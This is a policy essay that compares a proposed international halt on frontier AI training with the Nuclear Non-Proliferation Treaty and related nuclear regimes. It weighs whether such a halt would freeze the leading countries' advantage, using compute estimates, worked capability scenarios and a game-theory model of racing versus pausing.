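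Members of the NPT could in theory change its cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states, but Article VIII requires a majority that includes all five of those states, so any one of them can keep the group closed. The treaty makes it legally impossible for other members to join the group, whereas an ordinary cartel makes it expensive for newcomers to enter the market.

### India's refusal

The UN General Assembly endorsed the draft treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India, Brazil and France were among those that abstained, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections. India has never signed the treaty.

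*NPT@50* (Kumar 2020) traces India's decision not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty through Indian government archives. One dispute concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The United States wanted to bar other countries from building the devices and offered to sell them the explosions as a service. M.A. Husain, who represented India at the negotiations in Geneva, called such proposals "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly". Critics now make a similar complaint about AI, that a few states would keep the technology and rent it to the rest.

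Husain was less indignant in private. *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret paper for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, listed four public objections to the treaty: it did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without weapons. Husain told her that India could keep using the first objection but should know that its stance was "purely tactical", because the treaty was about the spread of weapons to new states. He also thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable.

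P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, instructed India's UN delegate that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. Those interests included the option of building a bomb, since China had tested one in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Kumar concludes that the government had decided to reject the treaty before the final draft existed. Officials even planned to respond to any improvements in the text by welcoming them and saying they did not go far enough.

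None of this makes the objections false, just as a company's profit motive doesn't disprove its warnings about AI. The treaty did divide states by date and subject only some of them to inspection. But the archives show that a government can complain of unfairness even when no fairer text would persuade it to sign. If the founders of a halt improved its terms, they might win over many hesitant governments but still fail to persuade one that wanted to keep its own route to superintelligence open.

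Husain's note also records the superpowers telling India privately that they had to maintain their lead over China for as long as China went on developing nuclear weapons. Amodei publicly gives almost the same reason for limiting his proposed slowdown to the length of the American lead.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five more devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), is still the best-known statement of the Indian complaint. He objected to a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots" and to a closed club of five powers. He asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five made the world safer. If deterrence worked for Western countries, which insisted on keeping it, he saw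 no reason why it would not work for India.

A defender of the treaty can answer that every additional arsenal adds some risk of war, theft or accident, whoever owns it. That is a good reason to stop at five nuclear powers, but it is an equally good reason for those five to disarm, and Singh complained that they would not.

Singh was especially bitter about the treaty's extension in 1995. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period, and on 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. He thought this legitimised the existing arsenals "in perpetuity" and left India no option but to arm openly. His conclusion about India is debatable, since the security threats he described, from China and Pakistan, had little to do with the treaty's expiry date. But he was right that the extension took a bargaining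 tool from the other members, who can now complain or leave but can no longer threaten not to renew the treaty unless the five nuclear-weapon states disarm.

Several states foresaw this, and Husain's note lists amendments that other governments were proposing in 1968. Spain wanted the treaty to last only 20 years, Burma wanted the right to withdraw if the nuclear powers failed to disarm within a reasonable time, and Romania wanted members to examine what to do if no specific disarmament step had followed within five years. The final text provides for conferences to review the treaty but attaches no consequence to a lack of disarmament. MIRI's draft halt agreement has no end date, so countries that joined it would be in the same position as the NPT's members since 1995, when that treaty was extended indefinitely.

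Singh did not want India to stay among the have-nots until everyone disarmed, and one of his headings was "Join the Club". He offered the world a choice between universal disarmament and equal security for all, and declared that India was now in fact a nuclear-weapon state, whatever the treaty's definition.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Article IV's promise of technology depends on the governments that can supply it. In 1975 seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. India had made the plutonium for that test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group decides by consensus.

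King's College London reports that by April 1992 the group had also agreed to control dual-use items, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and to supply only states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Lawyers had commonly read the treaty as requiring inspection only of whatever a supplier exported. The suppliers therefore tightened the conditions of trade among themselves, without amending the treaty or asking most of its members. *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India's NSG Bid* (2016), from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says the new rule cut India off entirely from world nuclear commerce.

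India could not claim that this broke Article IV, because it had never joined the treaty. The complaint that suppliers have narrowed the article comes from countries that did join. *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), made on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, stressed the right to peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination. The Movement has long objected to what it considers undue restrictions on exports to its members.

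Outsiders have persistently criticised the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a cartel or a club, according to *India's Participation in the NSG* (Biswas, 2015). In response, the group replaced "membership" with "participation" in its public description of itself, but did not change how it took decisions. An official who worked on the text said the new wording was meant to discourage the impression that the group was a cartel or a club.

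But the suppliers had non-commercial reasons for their restrictions. In October 1974 a French company contracted to build Pakistan a plant that could have separated 100 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than a dozen bombs. France was then outside the NPT and free to sell the plant. After joining the group, France ended the contract in 1978. The suppliers tightened their rules in 1992 after inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme with dual-use goods bought abroad. If suppliers had treated Article IV as a right to buy anything, Article II would have been much easier to evade.

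The group's exceptions are harder to defend. In 2008 its members, then 45 countries, agreed to reopen nuclear trade with India. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called this a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime and said the members had given in to enormous pressure from President George W. Bush. Pakistan, which had also refused the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, got no exemption. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, argued that the group would have to consider Pakistan and Israel alongside India to avoid discriminating. Exceptions also favoured members. When China joined in 2004, it said it would keep supplying two reactors in Pakistan under a "grandfather clause", because the deal predated its membership.

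India suffered under the group's rules for three decades before the group made an exception for it. The founders of an AI halt might be tempted to treat India, their most powerful critic, the same way by offering it a seat or a special supply of chips. That would end India's complaint but change nothing for countries such as Kenya or Bolivia.

### Promises to disarm

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from under 40,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, while Article VI was in force, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Most of that reduction came from agreements and decisions by Washington and Moscow after the Cold War. It is the best evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states have made some progress toward disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and conclude them. At the 2000 review conference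 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which they have not done. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026.

States frustrated with this record negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. It bans nuclear weapons for every member on the same terms, with no exception for states that tested one before a certain date, so it is not open to the charge of discrimination. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it. A halt written by countries without frontier AI could also treat every member equally and fail because the countries with frontier AI stay out.

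The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to finish without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran rather than disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused it, objecting that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. When the conference's president then sought agreement on a procedural decision to strengthen future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

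The drafting of the conference's final document is more revealing than the conference's collapse. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, who had spent the conference attacking one another's arsenals, worked together to cut specific commitments from the draft. Earlier drafts had criticised the modernisation of arsenals and called for urgent disarmament. The final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. It also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean states may keep the weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That principle was the standard answer to Singh's complaint about the 1995 extension.

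Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the five nuclear powers afterwards that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the five ignored their own. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers, since many other states had shown a good deal.

China's position in the nuclear regime fits awkwardly with its statements on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls the NPT the cornerstone of non-proliferation. China's chief disarmament official told the conference that China had no interest in the multilateral arms talks Washington proposed, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal should bear the main responsibility. That position is not unreasonable, since China has far fewer warheads than the United States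 or Russia. But China belongs to the closed group of nuclear powers, and its government has found reasons to keep its arsenal.

### What the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that by the 1970s an American president might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today: the five the NPT recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty has 191 members. Of the 25 states that voted against it or abstained in 1968, all except India have since joined. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

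The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was describing a danger, not making a forecast, and many rich countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Others found the cost too high. North Korea joined the treaty, learned what it could and left in 2003. But the treaty's inspections let states that were tempted to build a weapon monitor their neighbours, which reduced one of the main reasons to build one.

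States without nuclear weapons are also among the main beneficiaries of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil and Argentina both abstained in 1968, and both ran secret nuclear programmes. A bomb in either country would have threatened the other far more than it threatened the United States. Each has been safer since both joined in the 1990s, although the United States still decides the size of its own arsenal. An unequal rule can therefore leave the disadvantaged side better off than no rule, and the same could be true of an unequal AI halt if AI is as dangerous as the halt's advocates fear. Critics instead compare the treaty with a fairer one that might have worked as well. Nobody has been able to test whether it would have, though the United States did once offer to give up its bombs.

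### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No state would keep a bomb. The plan was much closer in purpose to an AI halt than the NPT is, because it would have stopped the technology before it spread and taken it away from the leading country too.

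The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in the American plan. Other countries would first open themselves to inspection and hand over their nuclear industries, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states instead ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls at the same time or afterwards.

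The second objection was to Baruch's insistence that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Moscow, outvoted on most questions in the early United Nations, regarded the veto as its main protection. The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow could veto it.

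Both governments had mixed motives. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and might have refused any plan that stopped it. The United States would have held a monopoly throughout the transition and kept its knowledge of bomb design afterward. Still, the objections about timing and the veto would have been reasonable even from an honest government. A promise to disarm later gives little assurance if the state making it also decides when to disarm, as the history of Article VI shows.

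| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop building | Every state | States that had not exploded a device by 1 January 1967 | Every state, above the training ceiling |
| What the leaders keep | American bombs, until controls work | Their weapons, with a promise to negotiate | Models trained before the halt |
| Who can block decisions | Nobody, on punishment | Each of the five, on amendments | The United States and China |
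| End date | None | None since 1995 | None |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The largest difference is that a halt would bind the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union could sign the NPT and still add tens of thousands of warheads. If Washington and Beijing signed MIRI's draft, American and Chinese companies would have to stop training stronger models on the same day as everyone else. The leaders would also act at the start, so followers would not have to trust a promise about the future, as Article VI and the Baruch Plan both required. Critics who call the halt "another NPT" are therefore wrong about its main obligation.

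The comparison holds better for the models that companies may keep during a halt, most of which belong to American and Chinese companies. A ceiling that applies from the day a halt begins treats models much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967 treats states. A model built before the halt stays lawful, but an identical one built afterward does not.

Even so, the NPT's cutoff date and a halt's cutoff date prevent different things. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to share their weapons because the treaty exists to stop such sharing, so inequality is part of how the NPT works. A halt aims to stop new and stronger models, so an owner could let other countries use an existing model, or put it under joint control, without defeating the purpose. Sharing would have a limit, since a government with a full copy of a model might secretly train it further. But the founders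 could still reduce the gap a great deal, and they could not refuse on the grounds that the treaty's logic forbade it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for other reasons. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" that works because its members control indispensable materials, plutonium and enriched uranium. AI, in their view, has no such input. People can copy trained models endlessly because they are software, and many are already free to download. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China, and Chinese firms may eventually match the foreign companies that now dominate production.

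If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a halt would be hard to enforce and also hard to use as a cartel, because followers could get round it. Critics who expect a halt to lock in a lead must assume that its controls would work. But Horowitz and Kahn mostly discuss how to stop existing abilities from spreading, which is harder than stopping anyone from training a much larger model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would be very difficult while the frontier keeps advancing, and gives this as a reason to stop the advance.

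They also point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Japan and Germany became rich without nuclear weapons. AI is already in ordinary use in offices, hospitals and schools, so the uses permitted under an AI bargain would matter far more than those Article IV protects, and breaking the promise to allow them would do more damage. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* argues that computing power and models are becoming as necessary to an economy as energy or trade routes, and that rules that are fair among rich countries can be unfair to poor countries that start without computing power or models.

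India has experienced both kinds of control at once. According to the Cairo Review, by 1987 the Reagan administration had spent years debating whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because of India's nuclear programme and its ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine. An Indian official told today that limits on advanced chips would not affect ordinary uses might remember how long that licence took.

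Another difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the charge somewhat. Horowitz and Kahn note that even the crudest atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A country limited to AI slightly behind the best would therefore lose a little, whereas a country without the bomb has no deterrence. The strength of the charge depends on how large the gap is when the halt begins and whether followers may close it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be an exception, giving a lasting advantage to whoever built it first, but a halt would prevent anyone from building it.

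A halt would be harsher than the NPT on states that refuse to join or want to leave. India stayed outside the NPT, built a bomb, endured trade restrictions and was eventually let back into the nuclear market. An NPT member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, and it allows force even against states that never signed. MIRI's reason is that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas the world has survived nine nuclear powers. If that is true, the harsher terms are justified, but a state that doubted it would have much less room to refuse than India had in 1968.

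### A wartime alliance as the model

MIRI prefers to compare its plan with wartime alliances in which rivals cooperated because they faced a greater common danger. Its examples include the Allies of the Second World War; Athens and Sparta, which suspended their rivalry to fight Persia; and the Second United Front of 1936, in which China's Nationalists and Communists paused their civil war to resist Japan.

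A wartime coalition is meant to end once it defeats a threat, whereas the NPT manages weapons that some states will keep, and its members expected to live with it indefinitely. MIRI adds that good coalitions plan for what follows, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944, and that a halt should likewise buy time for research that would let it end. It concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army and is not external in the same way. Its proposal also keeps many non-proliferation tools, including export controls on chips and monitoring of who uses them.

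But a common enemy does not make allies equal or keep them united. Although France was an ally, its leaders were not invited to the Yalta conference of February 1945, where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the future of Europe. China's two parties were at war again within a year or so of Japan's defeat. The victorious powers designed the United Nations and gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes on its Security Council. Those countries still hold the seats, which are the target of Modi's complaint about the back row of decision making. The NPT recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states.

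## Would a halt freeze the leaders' advantage?

AI has no dividing line like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date. A country can be three months behind in one respect and a decade behind in another, and a halt might preserve the three-month gap without affecting the ten-year one.

The cartel charge is that a halt would lock in the leaders' advantage by preserving a gap between states that would otherwise have closed. Supporting it therefore requires showing both that the leaders would still be ahead after a halt and that other states would have caught up without one, since the leaders might instead have kept or widened their lead.

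### Four kinds of lead

A state can lead in AI by having the best model, the most compute, the most know-how or the most customers. Know-how means the experience of engineers who have trained large models and the methods their employers keep secret. Customers matter because their payments fund the next model.

The model gap is the easiest to measure, at least for open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its own index.

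In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier proprietary models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

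All of these comparisons probably understate the lead because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts.

The compute gap is far larger. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Wang says seven times. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the two countries shares of 77 and 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten in late 2025. The gap in chip production is even larger. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, in June 2026 gives figures of 6.89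 million chips for the American side and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's main supplier, both in units of one Nvidia chip. Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, so they have more compute than Huawei's output suggests.

Wang says the compute gap continues to widen, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a forecast that Huawei's computing capacity will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027.

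Evidence on whether open models are catching up with closed ones is mixed. The flagship open-weight releases that Raschka lists since 2024 mostly came out two to six months behind closed models, with no steady trend. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds open models about 4.4 months behind but improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, and a halt that stopped them before then would be a clear case of lock-in. Eleven months may be optimistic, because Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also says that the gap resets with every release cycle.

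### Five cases

The effect of a halt depends heavily on its design. In a hypothetical example, one point of capability equals one month of progress at the present pace. The leader has a model at 100, the follower has one at 94, six months behind, and a third state has no model of its own. All three are assumed to have the chips and engineers to build whatever the rules allow.

| Case | Leader | Follower | Third state |
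|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops where they are | 100 | 94 | No model |
| Common ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 after about six months | Up to 100 |
| Ceiling at 80, existing models kept | 100 | 94 | Up to 80 |
| Ceiling at 80, stronger models retired | 80 | 80 | Up to 80 |
| No halt, progress twice as fast, six months later | 112 | 100 | Whatever it can build |

If everyone stops where they are, the charge is correct. The gap of 6 lasts as long as the halt does, and the third state is not allowed to build anything.

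A common ceiling at 100 has the opposite effect. The leader can't advance, so the follower catches up, and the third state can too if it has the money. A fixed target is also easier to catch than a moving one. The follower can buy access to the leader's model and train on its answers, a technique called distillation. American companies consider this theft. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

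If the ceiling is 80 and existing models are kept, the gap between leader and follower stays at 6 points. The third state can lawfully build only to 80, however much money or skill it has, so it can get no closer than 20 points to the leader and 14 to the follower. China has less to lose from this arrangement than India, since China's companies would have strong models of their own to keep.

Retiring every model above 80 would close the gap. Whether the leaders would agree to that and how anyone would check are separate problems.

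Critics of a halt tend to leave out the last case, in which there is no halt and progress doubles in speed. Suppose the follower remains six calendar months behind. Six months later the leader has gained 12 points to reach 112, while the follower has reached the leader's old position at 100. The delay is still six months, but it now represents twice as much progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI which can do research would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal speed, a follower six months behind would lack what used to be five years of progress.

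Whether a halt would hurt a follower depends on how the frozen gap compares with the gap it would otherwise face, which could be 12 points, 60 or zero. A follower that expected to overtake the leader would lose a great deal under the first three designs, except the common ceiling, and even under the ceiling it would give up the chance to pull ahead.

### Where the draft's ceiling falls

The ceilings in actual proposals limit training compute rather than capability. MIRI's draft sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and allows existing models to be kept, so it belongs to the third case.

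How low is it in months? *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put the growth of compute in large training runs at about 4.5 times a year and the gain from better algorithms at about 3 times a year. Multiplied together, a year of progress was worth a factor of 13.5. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. A developer that started from its 4 × 10^24 FLOP and grew at 4.5 times a year would now be training with about 7 × 10^25, some seventy times the ceiling. The number of months that a factor of seventy represents is

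12 × log 70 / log 13.5 ≈ 20.

This happens to equal the gap between 100 and 80 in the example. By the same arithmetic, another proposal's ceiling of 10^25 would be about nine months back, and the highest ceiling, 10^27, would be above this developer's runs and work much like the common ceiling at 100.

The estimate is rough. The growth rate for 2022 to 2024 could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, and the leading American companies may well have trained on more compute than this trend predicts. Better methods, found before the halt or despite its research ban, would also allow more capable models under the same ceiling. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the ceiling when the agreement starts would be more capable than one trained at that scale in 2025, perhaps much more. A newcomer could therefore build a better model than it could have in 2025, but the leaders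 would have used the same years to build stronger models, which they would keep.

### What a kept model is worth

Besides selling a kept model, its owner can use it to train other models. A company with a model at 100 could train a smaller one on its answers, within the ceiling, and would probably get a better result than a newcomer using the same number of FLOP. The owner could also improve the old model. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, which an owner would add to a model already at 100, while a newcomer would have ten times that allowance but start from nothing. The limit applies to each run, and negotiators would have to decide whether several runs on one model count together.

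Open-weight models weaken this advantage a good deal. If a halt had begun on 3 December, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would stand at about 97 in the example, and adapted it within the same 10^23 limit. For ordinary use, the third state would then be 3 points behind the leader's public models instead of 20. But it still couldn't build such a model itself, choose its training data, or replace it when it became outdated. Open-weight models also lag further in cybersecurity, where governments care most about being behind.

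This relief would last only if companies kept publishing the weights of strong models until the halt. A company that expected a halt might stop publishing, because a private model would become much more valuable once nobody could train a rival.

The starting date would matter for the same reason. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. A halt on the first date would have frozen a gap about a third smaller. Companies would therefore hurry to finish their largest training runs before the deadline, and those with the most chips could finish fastest. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided such a rush by choosing a date that had already passed. A backdated halt would need a rule for the models that companies had trained since the chosen date, which again raises the question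 of whether to retire them.

The size of the gap a halt would freeze is hard to know in advance, because a company might have an unreleased model that is months ahead of anything it sells. The draft permits existing models whether or not they have been released. A government that accepted a halt because it thought it was three months behind might learn afterwards that it was nine months behind.

### Compute, know-how and customers under a halt

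Under a training ceiling, companies would keep their chips and use the ones that had trained models to run existing models instead. Parrack's point about numbers would still apply, because with nine times the compute and models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. RAND adds that China's compute shortage limits its ability to offer AI services abroad. So even the follower that reached 100 could put less AI to work than the leader.

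But this gap was already widening without a halt, so it is hard to call it lock-in. MIRI's draft might narrow it by reopening the chip trade to China, though the council's cap on world chip production could preserve the leaders' advantage if it divided new chips in proportion to what each state already had. A cap that gave more new chips to states with few would narrow the gap.

Frontier know-how would stop growing, because the draft bans the research that produces it, but the people who have it would remain. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and many of them work in American companies. Wang notes that higher pay and more compute have drawn many Chinese researchers there too. During a long halt, some of these researchers would retire or take their knowledge elsewhere, so the American lead in know-how might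 shrink slowly.

One clause of the draft would favor the leaders. The coalition's technical body would share information about declared training runs, such as one in Brazil, with the two founders, the United States and China. American and Chinese developers would also report their runs to the body, but the clause doesn't entitle Brazil to any information about them. The purpose is to let the founders verify compliance, but they would also learn what everyone else was doing.

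Of the leaders' advantages, a halt seems least likely to preserve their hold on customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth. Mozilla says the best open model in September was three index points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. The leaders can charge more because their newest models are better than the open ones, and a halt would end the supply of newer models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits. If they are right, a common ceiling at 100 would hurt those companies more than any competitor has.

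A low ceiling on training would protect the leaders somewhat better, because nobody new could train a rival. They would still compete with one another and with every existing open-weight model.

### The opposite complaint

Chinese critics say that restraint would preserve the American lead, but many Americans say it would give the lead away. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that winning in AI means either publishing the open model everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Open models are already China's strength, with Alibaba's Qwen downloaded three billion times in six months. Tests and inspections that assume someone controls each model would discourage American companies from publishing their own.

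The simplest version of this objection concerns an American halt that China does not join. In the example, the follower would pass the leader after six months if only the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues admit that even their agreement, a joint halt, "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

That phrase is accurate about the future lead but misleading about the present one. Under the draft, American companies would keep their models at 100 while Chinese companies kept theirs at 94. The Chinese complaint is that the United States would keep this 6-point lead, while the American complaint is that it would give up the chance to widen the lead to 12 or 60 points.

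Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that even an American slowdown would slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for a follower that depends on the leader, and Wang agrees that distillation has helped Chinese companies stay close. But Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily stop at 100. They would lose this help just as they drew level, and nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress depends on it.

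Parrack argues that the United States can risk slowing down because its companies have more compute. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast because some experiments have to wait for others. That speed would help the United States recover from a slowdown, but it would not let the country extend its lead during a binding halt. He adds that a lead of a few months is worth little if a rival can steal a model's weights overnight, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

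The two complaints rest on incompatible forecasts. A halt locks China out only if China would otherwise have caught up, and it deprives the United States of a larger lead only if the Americans would otherwise have pulled away. But each government could believe the forecast that favors it. Both would then see a halt that froze the present gap as a loss, and an agreement would be hard to reach even if it treated them evenly.

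Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, write that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might get China to sign, but it would also confirm what Chinese officials say about American motives.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

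Critics of a moratorium often argue that no self-interested state would keep to one. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when this reasoning holds. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute.

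The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets a payoff of 1. The other gets 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if coming second is as good as winning. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. Racing while the rival pauses improves a state's chance of winning.

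Suppose the frontrunner pauses. The laggard's best answer is to pause as well if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

Here s, set at 0.85, is the chance that a state that wins by racing stays in control. P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B, the boost from racing, is (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The frontrunner's condition is the same, with 1 − P in place of P. Because P is more than a half, the laggard must fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause. The laggard would probably lose a safe contest, so it has more to gain from cutting corners.

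With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues use, the formulas give these results for different values of C:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
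| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A C of 4 means that losing control is four times as bad as winning is good. A government that took extinction seriously would choose a higher number, and one that expected an expensive accident might choose a lower one. In the second column of results, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, which makes inspections valuable. A frontrunner with a large lead doesn't need that trust, because it feels safe enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard may then use the pause to sprint.

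The model assumes that a pause neither ends the contest nor changes each state's chance of winning. If the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both states race, it still has 73 per cent when both pause, so it keeps its lead. This is part of the reason the laggard is more reluctant than the frontrunner to pause. The laggard is easier to persuade when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that coming second is worth 30 per cent of winning, the cost at which the laggard will join a pausing frontrunner drops from 2.8 to about 1.7.

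Some of the other assumptions are less favourable to a moratorium than they look. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts who disagreed widely. At 5 per cent, the same laggard would need a C of about 4.8. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state chooses only once, that governments are single rational actors, and that both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. They expect that adding more states would make a stable pause less likely. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and relies heavily on open letters, American polls and a summit in Britain, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Beijing.

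A third state has no move in this game because it cannot win, but it would still share the catastrophe. By the game's payoffs, it should want the other two to pause however small C is, even if the pause fully preserved the frontrunner's lead. But the game's only prize is superintelligence, and the third state may want an AI model at 90 for its own hospitals and companies, which a ceiling at 80 would also forbid.

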